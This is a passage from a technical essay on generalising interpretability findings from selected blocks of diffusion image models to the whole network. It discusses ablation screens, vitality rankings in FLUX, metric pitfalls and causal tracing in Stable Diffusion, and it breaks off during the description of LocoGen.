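# Generalising interpretability findings from selected blocks to a whole diffusion network

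## The parts of a diffusion network and the claims made about them

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time, guided by a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, SDXL, PixArt-α and FLUX all work this way. One large neural network, built as a sequence of blocks, removes the noise by running repeatedly on its own output.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does by what goes on inside it. Researchers can seldom give every block of a diffusion network the same attention, so they usually work out what a few blocks do and then describe the whole model. The accuracy of that description depends on exactly what it claims and on what the unexamined blocks do.

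### From noise and text to an image

Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so at the last step only noise remains. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) writes the network as a function $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, which learns to predict the noise from the noisy image $x_t$, an encoding $c$ of the caption and the step number $t$. Generation reverses the process. The model starts from pure noise, and at each denoising step it predicts the noise and subtracts some of it. Most models do all this on a compressed version of the image, the latent $z$, and decode it into pixels at the end. FLUX learns the direction from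 noise to image instead of the noise itself, but it also runs one network repeatedly.

SDXL takes 20 or more passes in the experiments in *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), while SDXL Turbo, a faster model distilled from SDXL, needs between one and four. Any finding about a block is therefore about that block at a particular step or steps.

Two designs dominate. A U-Net shrinks the image representation along a downsampling path, passes it through a middle part and enlarges it again. A diffusion transformer (DiT) is a plain stack of transformer blocks. In both, a transformer block adds to what it receives and does not replace it. Surkov and colleagues write this, for block $\ell$, as

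$$D[\ell]^{out} = D[\ell]^{in} + \mathcal{T}[\ell](D[\ell]^{in}, c)$$

Here $D$ is the residual stream, the running representation that holds one vector for each location in the image, and $\mathcal{T}[\ell]$ is the block's update to it. Because the update is added to the stream, a researcher can delete the update and the stream still reaches the next block, so the network still produces a picture.

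Text gets in through attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). In a cross-attention layer each image location $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and each token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The location takes in a weighted sum of the values, with weights

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

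where $d$ is the length of the vectors. U-Nets of the Stable Diffusion family use this arrangement, and normally every cross-attention layer receives the same encoding $c$. PixArt-α and SANA, two diffusion transformers, use cross-attention as well. FLUX does not. As Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, describe it, FLUX keeps a separate text branch beside the image branch, updates both from block to block, and lets them meet in shared attention layers. By the middle of FLUX the text vectors have already mixed with the image, so "the prompt that this block receives" is a less definite thing there than in a U-Net.

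Many of these models also use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence. At every step the network runs once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler pushes the prediction along the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

Anyone who changes a block must choose whether to do so in one run or both, and a bad choice can hide a real effect. Suppose the change shifts the network's prediction by $\delta$. Changing both runs moves the final prediction by only $\delta$, because the shift cancels in the difference between them. Changing only the prompted run moves it by $(1+w)\delta$, and adding the change to the prompted run while subtracting it from the other moves it by $(1+2w)\delta$. This assumes that both runs respond alike, which is only roughly true. Surkov and colleagues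 still saw the pattern in SDXL with an internal direction for tiger texture. Adding it to both runs produced no visible stripes even at double strength, and the best results came from adding it to one run and subtracting it from the other. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default, so the problem doesn't arise there.

### Interventions and measurements

An *ablation* removes a component's contribution. *Activation patching* copies the component's internal values from one run into another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey written mostly with language models in mind, cover both with one formula. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$,

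$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is some score of its output, and $\tilde h_S$ stands for the values that replace the originals. With zeros or averages for $\tilde h_S$, this is an ablation. With values from a run on a different prompt, it is patching. For a whole block, ablation with zeros just means $D^{out} = D^{in}$. In an image model $x$ has to include the starting noise along with the prompt, since a new seed gives a new picture regardless of what anyone did to the blocks. (Zeros have a drawback: later blocks may never have met such an input in training, and some of the damage can come from that.)

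A *prompt swap* changes the text that some components receive but leaves every component running. Basu and colleagues give most cross-attention layers of a U-Net a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and give a few selected layers the same prompt without the artist. If the picture loses Van Gogh's style, the selected layers were supplying it. FLUX has no fixed text encoding to exchange, so Zarei and colleagues run the model on both prompts and, at the selected blocks, replace the text-branch values from one run with those from the other. A swap and an ablation can rank the same blocks differently, because ablating a block also removes whatever it does with the image alone.

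Both methods treat a component as a unit. To see what is inside one, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite an internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$s = \sigma\big(W^{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{act}\big), \qquad h' = W^{dec}s + b_{pre}$$

The sparse autoencoder learns the $W$ matrices and $b$ vectors, and $\sigma$ is an activation function, such as one that keeps only the few largest entries. Training brings $h'$ closer to $h$ while keeping most entries of $s$ at zero. Each column of $W^{dec}$ is a feature, and the matching entry of $s$ gives its strength. Researchers name a feature by looking at the images and regions where it is active, then test the name by adding or subtracting the feature during generation.

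The dictionary's reconstruction is never exact, so part of an analysed block remains unexamined. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that different dictionaries can fit the same data about equally well, so a feature is one workable description among several. Tools for combining all these operations are recent. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit that covers patching, ablation and steering across modules and timesteps, describes earlier causal analysis of text-to-image models as fragmented.

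The score $M$ can be a *CLIP score*, which measures how close an image lies to a text in the common space where the model CLIP encodes both. It is used to check whether the image still shows what the prompt named. CLIP scores vary within a narrow range. Zarei and colleagues searched PixArt-α for the six adjacent blocks where swapping the prompt removed the most style, and the best choice lowered the average score from 0.2255 to 0.2023. This drop of about a tenth doesn't mean that nine tenths of the style survived, because an image without the style doesn't score zero. The same group found CLIP less reliable for style and added a dedicated measure of stylistic similarity.

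*LPIPS* estimates how different two images look to a person, without considering the prompt. A study needs both a perceptual measure like this and a measure of how well the image matches the text, because the two can disagree. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, suppressed the tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention in Stable Diffusion 3, over 553 prompts. Removing the token that drew the most attention at each step did not worsen the match between image and text, but it changed the picture perceptually about six times as much as random masking of the same size. These tokens therefore seem unimportant if judged only by the CLIP score and important if judged only by perceptual distance. Neither measure shows which aspect of the picture changed.

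### How much of the network a subset is

"A few blocks" can mean most of one network and a sliver of another.

| Model | Design | Unit counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | U-Net | cross-attention transformer blocks | 11 | Surkov and colleagues |
| SDXL | U-Net | cross-attention layers | 70 | Basu and colleagues |
| PixArt-α | diffusion transformer | blocks | 28 | Zarei and colleagues |
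| FLUX | diffusion transformer | blocks | 57 | Zarei and colleagues |
| SANA | diffusion transformer | blocks | 10 | Zarei and colleagues |

One block is a tenth of SANA and less than a fiftieth of FLUX. The two U-Net rows describe essentially the same architecture at different levels of detail. A U-Net block there is a group of transformer layers, each with its own self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward part. The papers use "layer" and "block" loosely. Zarei and colleagues use both words for the same thing in a diffusion transformer, and Surkov and colleagues call one block of FLUX "layer 18".

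The fraction of a network that a study covers also depends on the unit counted. Surkov and colleagues analyse four of SDXL Turbo's 11 blocks, a little over a third, but those four blocks hold ten transformer layers each, so they contain 40 of the network's 70 cross-attention layers, well over half. Barez and colleagues give good advice in asking authors to state what fraction of the model they examined, but the fraction means little without its unit. Selection can also happen inside the blocks, where a count of blocks wouldn't show it. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace circuits through FLUX.1-schnell by imitating the feed-forward sublayers of its double-stream blocks, which process text and image in parallel.

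### Four claims

Suppose a study has examined some blocks and found something. It could be claiming any of the following.

1. Existence: at least one component in the analysed set has a causal effect on the image that a person can describe.
2. Set-wide effect: every component in the analysed set has one.
3. Uniformity: every component in the network has one, to a similar degree.
4. Completeness: the analysed set accounts for all, or nearly all, of the behaviour in question.

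An existence claim that is true of the analysed blocks is also true of the whole network, no matter how researchers chose the blocks. The blocks are part of the network, so if one of them has an interpretable effect, the network contains a component with that effect. None of the other claims on the list carries over this way, and a toy case shows why.

Take a network with four blocks, A to D, and a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the picture shows Van Gogh's style. Write $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ for the blocks, each 1 when the block runs and 0 when a researcher has ablated it. The study examines A and B. Ablating either one brings the score from 10 down to 5, and ablating both brings it to 0. At least three different networks would give exactly these readings:

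| Network | Score | C ablated | D ablated | Only A and B running | Uniformity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $5a+5b$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | false | true |
| Q | $(5a+5b)(1+c)(1+d)/4$ | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | true | false |
| R | $(5a+5b)\,c$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | false | false |

The "true" for Q assumes that a person can describe what each of the four blocks does. Existence and the set-wide claim hold in all three. Uniformity holds only in Q, and completeness holds only in P. No further measurement on A and B alone would distinguish the three, so an experiment on C and D is needed.

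The table also shows that the claims can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Uniformity implies the set-wide claim, which implies existence. Completeness requires the most evidence but falls outside this chain. It also tends to conflict with uniformity, because if A and B account for the whole effect, C and D contribute nothing to it. A paper that locates style in three of 70 layers is making a localisation claim, and if it means that the other 67 don't matter for style, it is also making a completeness claim. Neither claim supports the suggestion that the whole network is interpretable to the same degree.

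Running only the analysed blocks tests whether they are sufficient, but even this test can mislead. Suppose the score is $10\max(a, d)$, so that either A or D alone can produce the full score. The score is 10 with only A running, so A is sufficient, but it is still 10 when A is ablated, so A is not necessary. If someone edits the Van Gogh style out of A, the network still produces it through D. For this reason among others, Barez and colleagues warn against taking a sufficient circuit for a complete one. Joshi and colleagues describe the corresponding shift from claiming "a circuit that produces the behaviour" to claiming "the circuit". According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. A completeness claim ought therefore to state how much of the behaviour the circuit explains.

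It seems unwise to assume that the layers of a diffusion network are alike. *FairFlow* (2026), reviewing layer-by-layer work on diffusion transformers, calls the importance of layers "highly non-uniform". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives a similar warning about language models. It found many SAE features whose automatic labels didn't match their behaviour, and argues that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be representative of the rest.

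Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. This was a pilot, and the grading relied largely on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use out of habit. I would treat the result as evidence about wording at most, and the findings themselves may be fine.

### Reading a block and controlling the output

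The phrase "an interpretable causal effect" combines two conditions, and a block can meet one without the other. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, adopts a separate definition for each. A feature is observable if some map recovers it from the network's internal values, and controllable if someone can steer it by injecting modified values into the activations. For a diffusion block, observability means being able to tell from the block's values what the picture contains or will contain, and controllability means being able to change the picture in an intended way by changing the block.

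A block's features can be easy to interpret but give little control over the image. In SDXL Turbo's middle block, Surkov and colleagues found features that respond to necks, to chests, or to the left border of the main object, specific enough for a person to name. Turning most of them up or down had very subtle effects on the image. This can happen when a block carries information from an earlier block, but later blocks make little use of it or get the same information elsewhere. According to Joshi and colleagues, a common error in the field is to conclude that a model uses information because we can decode it.

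It is also possible to control the output through a block without reading what the block represents. The same SDXL Turbo study includes a crude baseline that takes a block's entire update from a region of one picture and adds it to another picture. This worked very well for editing, though it requires no knowledge of what the update contains. A direction that reliably steers the output may mix several concepts or exploit a route that the network doesn't normally use, so Joshi and colleagues treat successful steering as proof only that the direction can control the output. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites a finding that the features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output. If diffusion networks behave similarly, a study that selects blocks by how much an ablation changes the picture will tend to pick blocks that are useful for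 control and may miss readable ones.

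## Screening all blocks to decide which to analyse

Most studies choose which blocks to analyse by intervening on one block at a time, scoring how much the image changes, and keeping the blocks with the highest scores. They screen first because the later steps take much more work. Surkov and colleagues collected activations from 1.5 million prompts to train their sparse autoencoders for SDXL Turbo, and few groups would want to train and interpret one for each of FLUX's 57 blocks.

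This kind of screen requires choosing an intervention, a set of prompts and seeds, a score, and a cut-off for which blocks to keep. Any of these choices can change which blocks a study describes, and some researchers have made them much more carefully than others.

### Eleven blocks judged by eye

Surkov and colleagues deleted the update of each of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and inspected the pictures generated for five prompts, which ranged from a cartoon of a dog with a ball to a subway carriage full of frogs. They chose to analyse four blocks from around the middle of the network: down.2.1 on the downsampling path, mid.0, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on the upsampling path.

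Two of the four blocks had obvious effects. Removing down.2.1 changed the framing and the sizes and orientations of objects. Removing up.0.1 took away most of the colour and texture. Surkov and colleagues call the effects of the other two "more subtle". up.0.0 seemed to add local detail while the composition stayed mostly intact, and they found the effect of mid.0 hard to describe.

The cut-off is difficult to judge from this. If a subtle effect was enough to keep a block, the seven rejected blocks must have had weaker effects. But the screen produced no scores, so a reader can't tell whether the most influential rejected block came close to mid.0 or did almost nothing. The screen needed 55 ablated pictures. Using 64 prompts would have needed 704, which would take little compute compared with training the autoencoders.

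SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, as Surkov and colleagues acknowledge. The two findings are more plausible because other people had noticed the same thing, but whoever looked at the pictures also knew what they were likely to see, which could have biased their judgement. A fairer test would hide the block names from the judges and mix in pictures from the rejected blocks.

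The 11 blocks also differ in size. The four that passed the screen have ten transformer layers each, while the rest average about four. Deleting a larger block removes more computation, so any screen that deletes whole blocks favours large ones. One could correct for this by ablating the same number of layers in each block, or at least report the layer count beside each result.

### Layer 18 of FLUX

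Surkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on layer 18 alone of FLUX-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only a few steps. They say they chose this layer because its activations had higher norms (greater vector length) than those of other layers, and because exploratory ablation, patching and steering all suggested it had a high impact. They publish no figures for these exploratory tests.

The autoencoder learned from the update that layer 18 makes to the image stream. The edits, however, added a feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, which is 39 of FLUX's 57 blocks, counting them all in order from zero. The edited pictures are therefore good evidence that the feature is useful across the last two thirds of the network, but much weaker evidence that layer 18 is special.

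A large update norm is a poor reason to choose a block. Transformer layers usually normalise the residual stream before using it, so a later layer's output depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length. Suppose one block adds a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 100, and another adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 5, both at right angles to the stream. The first update is five times as long as the second, but it turns the stream by about 6 degrees, compared with about 22 for the second.

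Part of a large activation may also be the same for every prompt, and that part carries no information about the picture. Li and Ye cite a finding that the keys and values in diffusion transformers cluster tightly around a constant specific to each layer. A norm would mostly measure that constant. Surkov and colleagues were aware of the general problem and rescaled individual neurons before ranking them across SDXL Turbo's blocks, because the ranges differ between layers.

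Layer 18 was still probably a good choice. The best evidence comes from another group, which tested every block of a different version of FLUX.

### Bypassing every block of FLUX

Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, wanted to edit pictures by copying information from an original picture into the edited one, and needed to know where in FLUX to do the copying. They use "layer" for a whole block. They ablated each block in turn by bypassing it, and defined its vitality as

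$$\text{vitality}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in S,\; p \in P} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(s,p),\, M_{-\ell}(s,p)\big)$$

Here $M_{\text{full}}(s,p)$ is the picture that the complete model makes from seed $s$ and prompt $p$, $M_{-\ell}(s,p)$ is the picture without block $\ell$, and $d$ is a perceptual similarity, so a high value of $d$ means that the two pictures are alike. The vital layers are those above a threshold:

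$$V = \{\ell \mid \text{vitality}(\ell) \ge \tau_{vit}\}$$

The supplement to the conference version of *Stable Flow* (Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) describes 64 prompts that ChatGPT wrote when asked for diverse objects in different environments, with the focus on one main object. The researchers paired each prompt with a seed and generated every picture in 15 steps, making 3,648 ablated pictures for the 57 blocks. They compared pictures using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. The ten vital layers of FLUX.1-dev, counting from zero, are 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. They add that layer 2 can be dropped in practice.

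They give no value for $\tau_{vit}$. They repeated the ranking with three other similarity measures, and each of the four lists has exactly ten entries, which suggests that they chose to keep ten layers rather than apply a threshold.

| Measure | Ten most vital layers, most vital first |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1, 0, 2, 18, 53, 28, 54, 17, 56, 25 |
| DINOv1 | 1, 0, 2, 18, 53, 56, 54, 25, 28, 17 |
| CLIP | 2, 0, 1, 18, 53, 56, 54, 4, 17, 3 |
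| LPIPS | 0, 1, 2, 18, 17, 56, 53, 54, 6, 4 |

Eight layers appear on every list, and layer 18 comes fourth on all of them. Layers 25 and 28 appear only under the two related DINO measures, even though layer 28 ranks sixth under DINOv2. Avrahami and colleagues saw negligible differences when they edited pictures with the different sets. Edits still worked when they left out a fifth of the set, but when they left out more, faces and backgrounds began to change when they shouldn't have. Both checks rest on example pictures, but they suggest that the top of the ranking is more dependable than the bottom.

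Avrahami and colleagues' strongest evidence that their ranking is meaningful comes from a control. They copied attention information from the original picture into the vital layers, then into an equal number of non-vital layers. On a CLIP-based measure of similarity to the original, the vital layers scored 0.92 and the non-vital ones 0.72. The bypass test had therefore predicted the result of a different intervention, which is evidence that a screen's own scores can't provide.

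Vitality measures only how much the picture changes when a layer is bypassed. Layers 0, 18 and 56 all count as vital, but bypassing layer 0 leaves pure noise, bypassing layer 18 changes the global structure and the subject's identity, and bypassing layer 56 alters texture and fine detail. Layer 0 gets one of the highest scores because the network breaks without it, but a picture of noise doesn't show what the layer contributes. In Stable Diffusion 3, the same procedure picks layers 0, 7, 8 and 9. Bypassing layer 0 again leaves noise, and bypassing any of the other three severely distorts the picture. A layer that contributes to the picture can also score low because another layer does the same job when it is bypassed.

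### Borrowing the list

Later work with quite different aims has started from the ten layers. In *DiFuse*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve how a model answers questions about space, such as which of two objects is closer. They mainly study UniWorld-V1, which can both answer questions about pictures and generate them. They feed the internal values of one block in its image generator to the part that answers questions, so they need a block whose values are informative about layout.

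They take their candidates from the *Stable Flow* list. They exclude layers 0 to 2 because these are closest to the noisy input, and keep 18, 28 and 53 to represent different regions of the network. They say they added layer 17 to check whether the exact choice near layer 18 matters, but it was already on the list. They do not test layers 25, 54 or 56, or any layer outside the list.

| Layer | Average on general questions | Average on spatial questions |
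|---|---|---|
| 17 | 71.44 | 72.14 |
| 18 | 71.89 | 73.08 |
| 28 | 71.38 | 73.18 |
| 53 | 71.74 | 73.06 |

Fan and colleagues reasonably chose layer 18 for its balance of the two averages. But three of the four layers scored within 0.12 points of each other on the spatial questions, and other settings change the score much more. With layer 18 alone, increasing the strength of the added signal from 0.5 to 1.0 raised the spatial average from 72.08 to 73.68. In a control experiment using the final set-up, the same training scored 71.88 without added features, 72.80 with random features and 73.68 with real features. Random features therefore gave about half of the gain, which suggests that little of the score may depend on the layer.

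The order of the layers also gives a reason not to reuse a ranking for a new purpose. Layer 17, which is vital under all four similarity measures, did worst here, while layer 28, which is vital under only two, had the best spatial score. The screening included only layers from the vital list, so it can't show that they are better for this purpose than non-vital ones. Testing two or three randomly chosen non-vital layers would have settled that and would have taken only a few more training runs. Fan and colleagues use layer 6 for a second model, OmniGen2, but their comparison of source layers doesn't cover it.

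### Errors from too few prompts

The supplement to *Stable Flow* also gives a spread for each layer across the test pictures, which allows a rough estimate of how many prompts a screen needs. Avrahami and colleagues label these figures variances, but they look more like standard deviations. A typical figure for layers in the middle of FLUX is 0.08, and the average similarity for most layers is roughly between 0.8 and 1. A variance of 0.08 around such an average would mean that most pictures were near-copies of the original and the rest had almost nothing in common with it, whereas a standard deviation of 0.08 is plausible.

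The average over $n$ prompts then has a standard error of $0.08/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 with five prompts and 0.010 with 64. Choosing the highest scores makes matters worse, because luck helps a block to reach the top. If all blocks had the same true effect and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of 11 would on average still stand about 1.6 standard errors above the mean, and the highest of 57 about 2.3. In a network like FLUX, a screen with five prompts could thus produce a "leading" block whose advantage of 0.08 was entirely noise. With 64 prompts the figure falls to about 0.02. (These numbers are somewhat pessimistic, since every block is tested on the same prompts and part of the error cancels when one compares blocks.)

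None of this casts doubt on a block whose removal wrecks the picture, but it matters for blocks near the cut-off, such as the one ranked tenth in a list of ten or those with subtle effects in SDXL Turbo. The screen will also tend to overestimate the effects of the blocks that passed, so a study should estimate them again on prompts not used in the selection.

A screen can miss important layers if its prompts are too similar, however many it uses. The 64 prompts in *Stable Flow* each centre on one main object, so a layer that matters mainly for relations between several objects could score low on all of them.

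### A score that rewards copying

Even a large and careful screen can select the wrong layers if its score goes up for the wrong reason. Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, give a clear case. They worked with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a diffusion transformer with 60 blocks that changes an existing photograph according to a written instruction. Half of its image tokens stand for the source photograph and half for the new picture, which starts as noise. Li and Ye pull the attention keys of the new picture towards those of the source,

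$$K'_{\text{noise}} = \alpha K_{\text{src}} + (1-\alpha) K_{\text{noise}}$$

and treat the values in the same way. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ the new picture's keys are replaced outright. They applied this to bands of 15 blocks, on 100 editing instructions.

Their composite score is the plain average of two similarities. CLIP-T compares the new picture with the instruction, and DINO-I compares it with the source photograph. The idea is that a good edit follows the instruction and leaves everything else alone. The table gives the results for $\alpha = 0.3$, and its last column records Li and Ye's own judgement of whether the model still carried out edits.

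| Blocks changed | CLIP-T | DINO-I | Composite | Still edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2193 | 0.5565 | 0.3879 | yes |
| 0–15 | 0.2231 | 0.7539 | 0.4885 | no |
| 15–30 | 0.2190 | 0.5653 | 0.3921 | not given |
| 30–45 | 0.2203 | 0.5852 | 0.4028 | yes |
| 45–60 | 0.2036 | 0.8109 | 0.5073 | no |

Intervening in blocks 45–60 or blocks 0–15 produces near-copies of the source photograph that do not follow the instruction. Blocks 45–60 still get the highest composite score, followed by 0–15, because the score rewards similarity to the source.

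CLIP-T varies by about 0.02 across the table and DINO-I by about 0.25, so their average is in practice a measure of DINO-I. A program that returned the source photograph unchanged would beat the best method in the paper, which scores 0.4127. The unchanged photograph would have a DINO-I of 1, so its average would be at least 0.5 even if its CLIP-T were zero.

Li and Ye noticed the problem and rejected both bands, but their scores support this less than they suggest. They write that CLIP-T in the failed bands is at or below the level without any intervention. This is true of blocks 45–60, but blocks 0–15 score 0.2231, higher than both the unmodified model and the band they chose. Blocks 0–15 score higher than blocks 30–45 on each of the two similarities, so only looking at the images rules them out. Judgement by eye was the weak point of the SDXL Turbo screen, but here it caught an error that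 the scores missed, so a screen needs both scores and visual inspection.

Avrahami and colleagues encountered the same problem, but one of their measures could detect it. When they copied attention information into all of FLUX's layers instead of only the vital ones, similarity to the original rose from 0.92 to 0.98, but the score for whether the picture had changed in the same direction as the prompt fell from 0.14 to 0.00. A copy of the source picture cannot score well on this second measure. However, the measure requires a caption for the source picture, which Li and Ye's benchmark lacks.

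The strength of an intervention can also reverse a ranking. Blocks 30–45 have a higher composite score than blocks 15–30 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, but a lower one at $\alpha = 0.7$ (0.3333 against 0.3835), because the stronger push disrupts the later band and its DINO-I drops to 0.4383. The claim that editing happens in blocks 30–45 therefore applies only to a mild push on keys and values. A screen at 0.7 alone would have picked blocks 15–30.

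### How the best layer depends on the task

Rankings would disagree somewhat even if the scores were accurate and free of noise, because different tasks use different information and there's no reason one block should be best for all of them.

Finding the region that an edit should change is one example. In *Rethinking Where to Edit*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with editing models that handle source and target images side by side. They first use attention to get a rough mask of the image locations related to the instruction. They then average the internal features inside and outside the mask, and assign each location to the average its features more closely resemble. In their tests on Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, features from deeper in the network located the edit more reliably than attention did. A layer suits this purpose if its features separate the object from its surroundings,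 and such a layer could easily have a low vitality score.

The task also affects which part of a layer to read. To add an object, He and colleagues take the mask from the target picture, because the object doesn't exist in the source. To remove an object, they use the source, and to replace one, they combine both masks. Screening whole layers would average over this difference. A layer whose source tokens are excellent for removals could look mediocre because the study read its target tokens.

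The vital layers of FLUX have similar limits. Avrahami and colleagues use one set for adding objects, changing poses and altering scenes, but report that their method struggles to change a picture's style, move an object or replace a background completely. They attribute the trouble with style to the copying of attention information, so it doesn't show that style depends on a different set of layers. Still, "vital" in their sense can't mean "useful for any edit". Li and Ye likewise found that no single setting suited every category of edit. Removals and style changes did best with $\alpha = 0.5$ in blocks 30–45, replacements with 0.3, and additions with no intervention.

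In SDXL Turbo, too, a later benchmark by Surkov and colleagues relied more on the "subtle" up.0.0 than on down.2.1 for the edits it covered, the reverse of what the ablations had suggested. The screen showed how much a picture changes when a block is removed, while the benchmark used features that distinguish two similar pictures. If the group had kept only the two blocks with the most striking effects, it would have lost up.0.0.

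### What to report about a screen

A reader can only judge a selection if the paper describes the blocks that failed as well as the ones that passed. In particular, a paper should report:

1. Every unit it tested, with the numbering convention and the number of layers in each, along with any unit it excluded beforehand and why.
2. The exact intervention, including its strength, the denoising steps at which it applies and, for models with classifier-free guidance, whether it affects one run or both. Results at two or more strengths are better than one.
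3. The number of prompts and seeds, how the researchers chose them, and a standard error for each block's score.
4. The scores of all blocks, on at least two measures that could disagree. If people judged the pictures, the paper should state how many there were and whether they knew which block was missing.
5. Reference scores for trivial outcomes, such as an exact copy of the source and pure noise, and for an equally large set of blocks chosen at random.
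6. The cut-off, whether the researchers fixed it before they saw the scores, and which blocks would enter or leave if it moved a little.
7. The origin of any borrowed list, with the model version, the task and the measure behind it, and a test of some blocks from outside the list on the new task.

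## Locating the layers where a prompt takes effect

The screens described so far measure how much the whole picture changes. Many researchers instead need to know which layers add specific content, such as Van Gogh's style or the cartoon dog Snoopy. A layer can be vital to every picture without adding that content. To find the layers that do, they compare runs that differ only in the content of interest and check whether it appears.

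At least four methods locate the layers where a prompt takes effect. They intervene in different ways and test different sets of layers, and two of them produced nearly opposite results for Stable Diffusion 1. Samyadeep Basu led both studies, one from 2023 and one from 2024, so the dates are needed to tell them apart.

### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from work on language models, which had traced facts to a few neighbouring layers. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated three kinds of picture for each caption:

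1. In the clean run, the model receives the caption as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, Gaussian noise is added to the embedding of the words that name the content, such as "Van Gogh", and the picture no longer follows that part of the caption.
3. In the restored run, the caption stays corrupted, but at every denoising step one layer $a_i$ gets back the values it had in the clean run.

They write the last operation as

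$$\epsilon_\theta^{restored}[a_i]: \quad \epsilon_\theta^{corr}[a_i] = \epsilon_\theta[a_i]$$

and repeat it for each of the U-Net's 70 layers. (SDXL happens to have 70 cross-attention layers, but the 70 here are layers of every kind.) Going by the layer names, there are 16 self-attention, 16 cross-attention and 16 feed-forward layers, along with 22 ResNet layers, which are groups of convolutions that receive no text.

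The score is the average indirect effect. For a caption $c$ it is

$$\text{AIE}(a_i) = \big|\,\text{CLIP}(x^{restored}(a_i), c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{corr}, c)\,\big|$$

where $x^{restored}(a_i)$ and $x^{corr}$ are the finished pictures. The effect is "indirect" because the intact words can influence the picture only through the restored layer.

In practice Basu and colleagues drop the second term, since all layers share the same corrupted picture. This keeps the layers in order as long as restoring one doesn't make the picture match the caption worse. But a raw CLIP score doesn't show how much of the content came back. A more informative figure would be

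$$R(a_i) = \frac{\text{CLIP}(x^{restored}(a_i), c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{corr}, c)}{\text{CLIP}(x^{clean}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{corr}, c)}$$

which is 0 if nothing returned and 1 if the restored picture matches the caption as well as the clean one.

To decide which layers count as causal, the team took ten prompts for each kind of content and had people mark the restored pictures that were faithful to the caption. They kept the layers that passed on all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP scores, and used the lowest average as the cut-off for a larger set of captions. Every accepted layer reaches this cut-off on the ten prompts by construction, but the team does not report how many rejected layers also reach it. If many do, the content will appear to be spread across more layers than it is.

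The larger set had 560 captions for style, 560 for colour, 168 for objects and 56 for actions. The team left viewpoint and counting out of the main analysis because the unmodified model often got them wrong, which left little to restore.

Causal layers were spread across the U-Net, most densely on the upsampling path, and their distribution depended on the content. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. On the downsampling path, a ResNet layer restored objects and a feed-forward layer restored colour. The cross-attention layer in the middle block restored actions. Basu and colleagues nonetheless concluded that cross-attention layers are not causally important, which is surprising because text enters the U-Net through them.

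A further experiment replaced the whole caption with noise in all the cross-attention layers after the restored one. In the examples shown, restoring a single ResNet layer still brought back the right object. The values of one layer, supplied at every step, can therefore carry enough information that later layers don't need the caption.

The same method gave a very different result in the text encoder. Only one component there restored the content, whatever its kind: the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the words naming the subject. So causal tracing doesn't always produce a scattered answer. (In the 2024 study, Basu and colleagues found no such single component in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd, another text-to-image model.)

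### LocoGen

The 2024 method, LocoGen, is a systematic version of the prompt swap. Suppose the network has $M$ cross-attention layers $C_1, \dots, C_M$. For a chosen number $m$, LocoGen goes through every window of $m$ adjacent layers,

$$C' = \{C_j, C_{j+1}, \dots, C_{j+m-1}\}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, M-m+1$$

The layers in the window receive a prompt $T'_i$ without the content, and all the others receive the full prompt $T_i$. For styles and objects, each window's score is the average match between the resulting pictures $I_{ij}$ and the full prompts:

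$$a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIP}(T_i, I_{ij})$$

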